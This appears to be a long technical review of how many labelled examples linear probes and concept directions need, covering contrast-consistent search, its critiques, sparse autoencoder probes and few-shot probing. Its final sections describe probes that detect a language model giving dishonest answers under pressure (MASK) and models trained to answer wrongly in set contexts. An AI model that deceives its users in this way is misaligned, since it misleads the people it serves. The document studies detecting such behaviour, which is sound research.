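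A vector can score high on stability in this test even when it is inaccurate, because two random selections of 80 per cent share about 80 per cent of their examples. In a space with many dimensions, even a difference of means computed from shuffled labels would therefore have a cosine of about 0.8 between two selections. In the example with 50 images per class, the cosine between two selections would be 0.85, although each vector would be about 59 degrees from the true direction.

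### Why five images can be enough

The example assumed equal noise in all 2,048 dimensions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and this can greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, studied how well an image classifier's activations separate concepts it was not trained on. They took ResNet50, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and chose 1,000 new kinds, such as "coati" and "numbat". For each pair, they averaged the activations of a few training images of each kind and assigned new images to the nearer average. The weight vector of the resulting classifier is the difference of means. The table gives this classifier's average accuracy over all pairs; guessing would get 50 per cent.

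| Activations | Training images per concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 5 | 98.6% |
| Trained network | 1 | 92.0% |
| Trained network | none, only the concept's name | 93.4% |
| Untrained network | 5 | 56% |
| Raw pixels | 5 | 66% |

For the row without images, Sorscher and colleagues used vectors that represent words. They found a rotation, shift and change of scale that mapped the vectors for the names of the original 1,000 objects onto the network's activations for those objects. They then used the same mapping to predict an average activation for each new name.

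The untrained network did poorly, which shows that the earlier training made so few images sufficient. That training does not have to use labels of this kind, since networks trained without labels or on images with captions also did well.

To explain the accuracies, Sorscher and colleagues derived a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. The error on new images of concept a, in a comparison with concept b, is 1 − Φ(SNR_a). With m training images per concept, the main terms are

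SNR_a = ½·[‖Δ‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(d_a·m) + ‖Δ·U_b‖²/m + ‖Δ·U_a‖²].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R_a², R_b² | total variance of each concept's activations, added up over all directions |
| Δ | difference between the two mean activations, divided by R_a |
| d_a | effective dimension of concept a |
| U_a, U_b | directions in which each concept varies, scaled by how much it varies along them |

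The effective dimension, d_a, measures how many directions share the variance. If R_i² is the variance along direction i, then d_a = (Σ R_i²)²/Σ R_i⁴. Two directions with equal variance give an effective dimension of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. For the concepts in ResNet50's last feature layer, which has 2,048 neurons, the effective dimension was only about 35. Using 200 randomly chosen neurons therefore classified almost as well as using all 2,048.

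If the activations vary with standard deviation s along 35 directions and not at all along the rest, d is 35 in the formula for the angle. With the classes still 6s apart, five images per class give a cosine of 0.85 and an accuracy of about 99 per cent. A cosine of 0.9 takes nine images per class instead of 485.

This saving comes from the lower total variance. If the total variance stayed at 2,048s² but all of it lay along 35 directions, the standard deviation along each would be about 7.6s. With 50 images per class, the angle would still be 56 degrees, because it depends only on the total variance, but accuracy would fall from 95 to 59 per cent. Accuracy falls because more of the variance lies along the estimated vector when it is spread over fewer directions. Sorscher and colleagues therefore conclude that a higher effective dimension makes it easier to learn from a few examples, provided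 the total variance stays the same. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In its formula for the average error, the number of training samples is always multiplied by the effective dimension and a squared correlation, so doubling the effective dimension has the same effect as doubling the samples.

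The remaining terms in the signal-to-noise ratio describe other sources of error. If concept a varies more than concept b, the term with R_b²/R_a² is negative and new images of a are more often misclassified. For example, when a classifier used the network's activations to distinguish prairie gentian from plumbago after one training image of each, it correctly identified 87 per cent of new images of one flower but only 44 per cent of the other. This effect disappears as m grows. The last term under the square root remains, because it measures how much new images vary along the line between the two means. A classifier that takes this variation into account does better once there are more than about eight images per concept.

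The main terms leave out a source of noise that matters in the 2,048-dimensional example. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* uses a fuller formula, which adds a term for the overlap between the directions in which the two concepts vary. When both concepts have the same noise in every dimension, this overlap is as large as 1/d_a. For 50 images per class, the shorter formula predicts 98 per cent accuracy, while the fuller one gives the 95 per cent calculated earlier.

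Sorscher and colleagues tested whether vectors estimated from a few example images could classify new images, not whether they identified the network's internal concepts. A vector that separates coatis from numbats describes how those two animals differ, and comparing coatis with badgers would give a different vector. The experiments also didn't examine whether the network uses such vectors to produce its output.

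### A condition that leaves out the labels

A researcher with few labels would like to know in advance whether a probe will be reliable. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a condition that uses the matrix

Γ = E[h·hᵀ],

which is the average product of an activation h with itself. The k eigenvectors of Γ with the largest eigenvalues span the directions in which activations are largest on average, and the probe is restricted to these directions. The eigengap is the difference between the k-th and the next eigenvalue. From n examples, the researcher estimates Γ with an error of size ε. The theorem bounds the angle between the estimated and the true subspace:

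sin(angle) ≤ ε/eigengap.

Huang counts the probe as stable if ε is smaller than the eigengap. The number of examples needed grows roughly as (log d)/eigengap², so a probe with half the eigengap needs about four times as many. In tests on artificial data with 100 to 1,000 examples, the angles stayed within the bound, and the probe became unreliable with fewer than about 500 examples.

The matrix Γ contains no labels, although Huang describes it as capturing how activations relate to them. It is therefore the same whichever concept the researcher wants to find. Suppose each activation consists of two independent numbers with mean zero. One tracks the image's brightness and has a variance of 100. The other is 1 for striped images and −1 for the rest. With k = 1, the eigengap is 99, so the condition is easy to meet. But the leading eigenvector is the brightness direction, and a probe restricted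 to it detects stripes no better than chance. The theorem still holds because it compares the probe with the best one in the same subspace, which also does no better than chance.

The condition can also fail when a probe works. In the example with 2,048 dimensions, if the two classes are equally common and lie on opposite sides of zero, Γ has one eigenvalue of 10s² and the rest equal s². With k = 2, the eigengap is zero, so the condition fails however many examples are used. The difference of means still reaches a cosine of 0.9 with 485 images per class. Huang acknowledges that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and has not yet tested it on the activations of a real network.

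Since estimating Γ takes no labels, the condition is more useful as a check on the unlabelled stage. It indicates how many activations a researcher needs to reduce 2,048 dimensions to k reproducibly. They then need labels to choose the probe's k weights. Huang's theorem assumes the best weights are already known, so its sample size doesn't include those labels.

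## Truth directions found without labels

The directions in which activations vary most may have nothing to do with the concept a researcher wants, but some concepts have a logical structure that might help identify them. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so a researcher could search unlabelled activations for a direction that fits this rule. The researcher would then need labels only to tell which end of the direction means "true".

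### Answering each question both ways

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a truth direction without labels. The researcher turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and runs both through a language model. One text must be true and the other false, though nobody has recorded which.

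Call the text that ends in "Yes" x⁺ and the one that ends in "No" x⁻. The most obvious difference between their activations is the last word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

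[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Both terms are needed because a probe could minimize the first alone by outputting 0.5 for everything, or the second alone by outputting 0 for everything.

If a probe gives the two texts about cats probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1² = 0.01. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the offset swaps the two probabilities and leaves the loss unchanged. So even a perfect search can only divide the questions into two groups, without showing which group has the answer "yes".

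In principle, Burns and colleagues can tell without labels which group holds the true statements. If two statements fall in different groups, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is also false. The group that contains the joined statement is the false one. In their experiments, they instead used the correct answers to the test questions and reported whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups gave the higher accuracy. This raises the scores slightly. On 400 test questions, a split unrelated to truth would average about 52 per cent instead of 50.

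They tested six models on ten collections of questions, covering film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. Most collections supplied 600 questions for training and 400 for testing. The table leaves out one model, T0, whose original training included nine of the ten collections. The first column of figures gives the accuracy of the model's own answers, after an adjustment that makes half of them "yes".

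| Model | Own answers | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS was more accurate than the model's own answers for four of the five models, but its accuracy averaged 12.5 percentage points below that of a probe trained on the correct answers. More labels for deciding which of the CCS groups is "true" could not close this gap, because the CCS scores already use whichever naming gave the higher accuracy.

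A probe trained on one collection often worked on others with different answer words, so it was not just tracking a peculiarity of that collection. Burns and colleagues also began the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggests that CCS does more than read off the answer the model is about to give. The result is weaker evidence about lying, since prefixes with correct answers affected the models in much the same way.

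### Naming two groups

In 1995, Castelli and Cover studied a statistical version of the naming problem, in which a researcher has enough unlabelled data to determine the distribution of each of two classes but doesn't know which class is which. The survey *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) explains that the researcher then needs labels only to decide between two alternatives, and the classifier's error approaches the lowest achievable error exponentially fast as labelled examples are added.

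Let η be the share of cases in the first class, and let f₁ and f₂ be the two distributions. With n labels, the excess error shrinks roughly as exp(−Bn), where

B = −log[2√(η(1 − η))·∫√(f₁(x)·f₂(x)) dx].

The expression in the square brackets measures how similar a labelled case looks under the right naming and the reversed one. The integral is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The factor in front is 1 when the classes are equally common, but falls to 0.6 when 90 per cent of cases belong to one class, because we can then match the larger group in the unlabelled data to the more common label.

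If 5 per cent of cases fall on the wrong side of the split, a researcher who labels only one case has a 5 per cent chance of naming the groups wrongly. That chance falls quickly if the researcher labels several cases and goes with the majority.

| Labels | Probability that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 7 | 0.02% |

With five labels, for example, at least three have to be misleading, which has a probability of 10·0.05³·0.95² + 5·0.05⁴·0.95 + 0.05⁵, or 0.0012. In the long run, each additional label multiplies the probability by 2√(0.05·0.95), or about 0.44.

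A majority vote ignores how far each case lies from the boundary. If the two groups are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same spread, a researcher can name them more reliably by giving more weight to the clearer cases. With five labels, a researcher using this method names the groups wrongly 0.012 per cent of the time, a tenth as often as with a majority vote.

CCS makes more errors than this example assumes. At its average accuracy of 71.2 per cent, a majority vote over 13 randomly chosen labelled examples will name the groups correctly about 95 per cent of the time. For the same reliability, five labels are enough at the accuracy CCS reaches on UnifiedQA, while about 47 are needed for GPT-J. The labels don't improve the split itself, so CCS would still misclassify 38 per cent of questions on GPT-J even with the groups named correctly.

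Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, extend the theory to K classes and to groups that match the classes only approximately. They prove that, if the groups are equally common, a majority vote within each group names all of them correctly with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of labels reaches

K·log(K/δ)·(1 + 18/Δ²).

Here Δ measures how much more common the right class is in its group than any other class. With two classes, 5 per cent errors and δ = 0.05, Δ is 0.9 and the bound gives about 170 labels, although a single label is enough to name both groups correctly 95 per cent of the time. The bound's growth with K·log K is more informative, and comes from the need to draw at least one case from each group. With ten equally common groups, this takes 29 random cases on average, whereas a researcher who picks one case from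 each group needs only ten.

### Planted words and planted opinions

The theory of naming assumes that the two groups are the true and false statements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS loss does not guarantee this. A probe can minimise the loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the question mentions an animal. If the probe outputs p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for questions with the feature, and the reverse for the rest, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value.

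A second theorem covers probes that are less certain. Reversing a probe on any set of questions, including all of them, leaves the loss unchanged. For example, if the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1 for a question, these can be replaced with 0.1 and 0.9 without changing the loss, whatever happens to the other questions. Any probe can therefore be changed to give any other classification of the questions at the same loss. The proof uses a corrected loss whose second term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, which rests on the same difficulty as the rotated Gaussian variables.

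The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. Requiring the probe to be linear rules out few of them when the data set is small. By Cover's count, a linear probe on activations of 3,584 dimensions can produce practically any split of 600 questions. Which split training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

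Farquhar and colleagues tested this in practice by planting features in the questions. In the first experiment, the prompts for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, were film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points and also tried two simpler methods. One splits the examples along the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA), and the other sorts these differences into two clusters.

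Without the extra words "Banana" and "Shed", PCA, clustering and CCS all classified the reviews well. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. PCA and clustering instead separated the reviews with "Banana" from those with "Shed", and so did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting points.

Real data rarely contain such a feature, so the second experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and stated her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the reviews. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla, but it took several in a model trained to follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have tracked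 Alice's beliefs, and may only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the last word of the text.

That explanation doesn't fit the third experiment, where the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question being asked. Its examples showed her naming the topic of short texts correctly, except that she avoided the answer "company" because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they still did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer even for companies.

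CCS also agreed with PCA more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, although PCA does not use the rule about negation. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, PCA had averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy, only 1.1 points less than CCS. Most of the success therefore seems to come from pairing the texts, which cancels much of what they share, and from truth being prominent in what remains.

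A supervised probe did well in all these experiments, but Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the same examples they used to train it, so those scores don't show that supervision solves the problem. Their plots of the activations are better evidence, because in the first two experiments reviews of the same sentiment formed visible groups within the larger groups for the planted feature.

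### What labels can reject

A few labels can expose a split that has nothing to do with truth. Suppose a researcher labels eleven statements, each as likely to be true as false. If the split is unrelated to truth, each label has an even chance of matching it. The probability that all eleven match is 1/2,048, and the probability that none match is the same. Both outcomes count as complete agreement, because either side of the split could be the one that means "true", so an unrelated split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing the test. The "Banana" split would almost certainly fail.

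Balanced labels reduce the risk that an unrelated split of the statements will match them by chance. If nine in ten labelled statements are true and the unrelated split puts nine in ten statements on one side, each label has an 82 per cent chance of matching the split, and all eleven match in about 11 per cent of cases.

The test is also weaker when the researcher tries many splits and keeps the one that passes. Among 100 unrelated splits, the chance that at least one passes is about 9 per cent. Seven more labels bring that chance back below 1 in 1,000, because each label halves the chance that an unrelated split passes.

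A distractor that usually agrees with truth is much harder to reject. If Alice's opinion is correct for 90 per cent of reviews, there is a 31 per cent chance that eleven random labels all match it. A 95 per cent chance of at least one mismatch requires 29 random labels. A single mismatch would still be weak evidence against the distractor, because the split that follows truth also misclassifies some reviews.

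Only reviews on which the two splits differ help to show which is better. Suppose the researcher has both splits, one right on about 95 per cent of reviews and the other following Alice, and their errors are unrelated. They differ on 14 per cent of reviews, and the better split is right on about two-thirds of these. Labelling about 19 of these reviews would identify the better split with 95 per cent probability. If the reviews were chosen at random, it would take about 136 labels, because the splits agree on most reviews.

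But labels identify the right split only if annotators know the right answer where the splits differ. Suppose the distractor is what people generally believe. It differs from the truth exactly where people are mistaken, and annotators who share those beliefs will label these cases wrongly. Their labels match the distractor everywhere, so collecting more of them makes the wrong choice more certain. Farquhar and colleagues raise this problem for supervised methods in general, since a model may come to represent facts that people don't know.

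### Replies and later tests

One reply to the critique is to remove other prominent features before searching for truth. Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, group the pairs of activations into clusters and subtract each cluster's mean. If the "Banana" questions form one cluster and the "Shed" questions another, this removes the average difference between them. The most prominent remaining feature may still be something other than knowledge.

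Researchers could also add more logical rules. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tests whether CCS probes remain consistent when a statement is rephrased with the opposite polarity. This test can expose an unstable probe, but it may not distinguish the model's own beliefs from those of an imagined person, which can be just as consistent. Burns has suggested that a model contains only a few features with this consistency, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet.

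Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, made the problem easier to study by using models trained to give wrong answers in known contexts, which lets researchers examine the cases where a model's answer differs from the truth. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover correct answers from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. This result may not hold for models that learned their errors in other ways.

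Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for labels instead of a direction. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that maximises

α·(sum of log P(each label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions),

where the model itself supplies the probabilities and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels follow a single idea that the model can recognise from examples. The second rules out easy solutions, such as calling every statement true. The search usually starts from about eight random labels and revises them as it goes. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

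The method worked as well as training on the correct labels, both on questions about common misconceptions and on checking solutions to mathematics problems. It also reached about 80 per cent accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60 per cent for human annotators. The annotators' labels for the training examples were only 53.8 per cent correct, which helps explain why prompting the model with them did worse. These results concern prediction, since the method doesn't locate a variable inside the model.

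Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make the method fail. They preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. Coherence alone cannot reveal a private preference, so researchers have to convey it through labels or a description of what they want.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests are too easy, because truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built data sets that lack each of these properties and tried CCS, PCA, several kinds of prompting, and supervised probes trained on an easier task. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges.

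For the first challenge, they added features to pairs of mathematics solutions, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with one solution. Performance fell most when the added feature was most prominent. In another test, the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, but most methods classified the statements by political leaning. The resulting splits were based on features unrelated to correctness, so checking them against eleven balanced labels would usually rule them out. The researcher would still have to find another candidate, because the labels would not supply the right split.

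The second challenge used training sets in which 50, 99 or 100 per cent of command sequences were safe. The proportion matters because CCS starts by subtracting the mean activation. Suppose the truth of a text adds 1 to its activation along some direction and falsehood subtracts 1. If a share π of the "Yes" texts are true, the variance along this direction is 4π(1 − π). This is 1 when π is 0.5 but about 0.04 when π is 0.99, so other features can easily vary more. When π is 1, subtracting the mean removes the truth signal completely.

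The third challenge mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would give the value judgements intermediate scores, but the CCS loss rewards a confident answer to every question.

Canavan and colleagues also combined several unsupervised predictors, for example by averaging them, in the hope that at least one tracked truth. They also mixed unsupervised training with labels from an easier task. For their supervised probes, this task was judging which of two numbers is larger, where reliable labels are easy to get. Both approaches sometimes helped, but neither dealt reliably with the three challenges. The methods described as unsupervised also had some help from labels in these tests, because the researchers took whichever direction gave the higher AUC to mean "true".

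## Language-model probes trained on few or rare examples

An unsupervised search can return whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, so researchers who want to find a particular concept in a language model usually label examples of it. The number of examples varies widely. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) both computed concept directions as a difference of means in Gemma 2 models. The first used 25 sentences per concept, while the second collected 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples.

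A language model wrote the 25 sentences to order, so nobody had to label them. It wrote them as minimal pairs, which are two closely similar sentences of which only one expresses the concept. Whatever the two sentences share cancels in the difference of means. If the members of a pair share a fraction ρ of the variance in each dimension, the error in the difference of means over n pairs has variance 2s²(1 − ρ)/n in each dimension, instead of 2s²/n for unrelated examples. If ρ is 0.9, 25 pairs determine the direction as precisely as 250 unrelated examples of each class.

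Balasubramanian and Feizi tested their directions on ten concepts, such as references to JSON objects in text about programming. The average AUC was 0.89. It was 0.86 when the only negatives were "hard" ones, which stay on the same topic but avoid the concept. However, each concept had only two to eight hard negatives.

Palit and colleagues wanted to explain how a concept direction arises inside the model, so an accurate direction mattered more to them. But even thousands of examples don't show that the model uses the direction to choose its words. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the team found internal features that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the choice of the next token. Removing these features cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the token. Removing the features that contributed to both lowered the score by a similar amount and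 changed the token in 38 per cent of prompts.

### What a sparse autoencoder could save

A researcher might need very few labels if someone had already divided the activations into candidate concepts. Sparse autoencoders attempt this without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a long list z of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. In its simplest form it computes

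z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b) and x̂ = W_dec·z + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_enc and W_dec are matrices, and b and c are offsets. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ_i |z_i|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises large or numerous feature values. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activation. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

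Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma models. One of them has 16,384 features for activations of 3,584 numbers. At the layer most often used for probing, an average of about 408 of these features are active per token.

If one of the 16,384 features were active exactly when the concept is present, 24 labels would almost certainly be enough to find it. With 12 positive and 12 negative examples, an unrelated feature that is active half the time matches all 24 labels with probability 1/2²⁴. Since 16,384 is 2¹⁴, the chance that at least one unrelated feature matches is at most 2¹⁴/2²⁴, or about 1 in 1,000. Features active less often are even less likely to match, because they would have to be active on all 12 positives. A linear probe on the original activations, by contrast, can fit any labelling of 24 examples.

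The number rises quickly if the match is imperfect. A feature that is right in 90 per cent of cases typically makes two or three errors on 24 labels. If all the other features were active half the time, about two of them would make no more than three errors by chance.

A concept may also be spread over several features, for example if it is present whenever any of 16 particular features is active. There are about 2¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 16 features from 16,384, so it takes about 190 labels to make it equally unlikely that an unrelated set fits by chance. That is still far fewer than 3,584, but no longer clearly fewer than an ordinary probe needs when activations vary mainly along a few directions.

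### 113 tasks without an average gain

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether the saving occurs in practice in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token.

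The sparse-autoencoder probes first select the 16 or 128 features whose average values differ most between positive and negative training examples. A logistic regression then learns weights for these features, with a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero. The competing methods use the original activations and include logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared two toolkits, one with the sparse-autoencoder probes and one without. For each task, they picked the method with the highest validation AUC from each toolkit, then measured its AUC on test data. This imitates a researcher who cannot see the test results when choosing a method. Where the validation data would have been misleading, they compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

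| Difficulty | Range tested | Comparison | Result for sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkits | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive | Toolkits | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half flipped at random | Single probes | No average gain |
| Changed inputs | 8 tasks, some translated or reworded | Single probes | Often worse |

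The toolkit comparison is least informative for the smallest training sets. With 4 to 12 labels, the researchers validated each method on two held-out examples at a time, which gives only a crude ranking. With two or three labels, they held out no examples and chose the method that best fit the training data. But this weak validation doesn't explain the negative result, because the best sparse-autoencoder probes also scored lower on average when the researchers compared test results directly.

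The probes improved as they used more features, which suggests that few of the 113 concepts matched a single one. Even when a feature seemed to match, it could be too narrow. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because it responded mainly to the English words. Someone with twenty-four English labels would have selected this feature with great confidence, although it doesn't represent the phrase's meaning.

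Labels can also select a feature that tracks a spurious pattern in the data. In a task that separated human writing from ChatGPT text, a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to full stops had an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Logistic regression on the original activations also relied on punctuation. The autoencoder's features already had descriptions, which made the problem easier to see but did not prevent it.

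Another possible reason for the negative result is that current sparse autoencoders recover features poorly even when the features exist. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests this with artificial activations built from known features. The best sparse autoencoder detected those features with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for logistic regression on the activations. The logistic probes were trained on about 1.6 million labelled activations, so this comparison concerns the quality of the features, not the number of labels. But it shows that an imperfect sparse autoencoder can lose information that the activations contain.

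Results with wrong labels were more mixed. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and tested them on these disputed sentences. A probe with one feature matched the majority vote more often than a probe with 128 features, which matched it more often than logistic regression. A probe with one feature has almost no capacity to learn annotators' mistakes. On all the sentences together, however, the methods were about equally accurate. The majority vote may also be wrong, since native speakers in an earlier check had disputed only 13 per cent of labels.

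### Replies and stronger baselines

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders on a single data set about biological weapons, using each feature's largest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and the share on which sparse autoencoders beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens.

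Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported better results with sparse autoencoders. They converted each feature to on or off and used all the features. Their ordinary probes used only the last token. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that these results need not contradict the 113-task study, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens. It warns against attributing the whole disagreement to how the studies combine tokens.

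In Balasubramanian and Feizi's test, sparse autoencoder features detected their concepts with an average AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.89 for the directions from 25 sentences. The test should have favoured sparse autoencoders, because each of the ten concepts was the written description of a known feature. However, a language model wrote the descriptions after seeing examples of what activates each feature, so some may have been inaccurate. A feature with an inaccurate description might still represent a different concept well.

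They also added each direction to the model's activations while it generated text. With the directions from 25 sentences, a language-model judge scored the text 0.78 for relevance to the concept, compared with 0.42 for the sparse-autoencoder features. When the score also counted fluency and whether the text followed the user's instruction, the figures were 0.20 and 0.02. Both methods changed the output but usually lowered its quality.

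### Do the same features appear again?

Even if 24 labels pick out one feature, the result depends on that feature being part of the language model rather than a product of one training run. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) examined how the features depend on the amount of unlabelled data. They compared sparse autoencoders trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million.

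Ghosh and colleagues compare features using the same one-to-one assignment that Fokkema and colleagues use to match concepts with variables. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and one in the decoder, and the two kinds are matched separately. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in the reference under both matchings and both pairs of directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. The table gives results for two types of sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. ReLU is the simple form described above, and BatchTopK keeps only the largest feature values in each batch.

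| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so even features counted as shared can point in noticeably different directions. Below that level, matched features may have little in common. One feature from the smallest training set responded to medical words, while its match in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

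The smaller training sets affected prediction much less. In two settings of the ReLU autoencoder, the best single feature classified 76 to 79 per cent of examples correctly after 5 million tokens, compared with about 81 per cent after 500 million. A researcher could therefore find a useful feature after either amount of training, but the two features might not be the same.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features learned from a smaller random sample approach those learned from the full sample as both samples grow. But the proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of its features, a condition that more data cannot guarantee.

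Their comparison changes the amount of data, but the random starting point matters too. Paulo and Belrose, whom they cite, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points learned substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that these unstable features carry little predictive information and lie in small subspaces that do recur. If so, the activations determine the subspace but not the axes within it, as with the rotated Gaussian variables. In a five-dimensional subspace, a researcher would have to estimate five weights instead of choosing one feature. That takes more labels, but far fewer than estimating 3,584 weights.

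### From one to ten positive examples

The 113-task study reduced positive and negative examples together, or kept at least 5 per cent of each. When the behaviour is rare, the imbalance can be much larger. A company may have thousands of ordinary conversations and only three confirmed cases of an assistant deliberately deceiving its user. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first presented at a workshop in 2025. They note that earlier low-data studies, including McKenzie and colleagues' (2025) work on detecting high-stakes conversations, either shrank both classes equally or used milder imbalances.

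One task was to use Gemma-2-9B's activations to detect spam emails. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B in the MASK benchmark. In MASK, the model first answers a neutral question, which establishes what it believes, and then receives a second prompt that pressures it to say something else. For example, the user might say that their boss gives a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower and that the model must agree. Tyagi and Heimersheim used only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, so that a wrong answer under pressure was dishonest and not just mistaken.

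For each number of positives, they trained some probes with equally many negatives and others with many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows how much the extra negatives improved the average of the five best types of probe. Recall is the share of positives that a probe detects at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The text messages test whether a probe trained on spam emails also works on another kind of spam.

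| Positives | Test data | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Emails | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| 1–10 | Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| 1–10 | Text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| 50–150 | Emails | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| 50–150 | Dishonest answers | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| 50–150 | Text messages | −0.011 | −0.059 |

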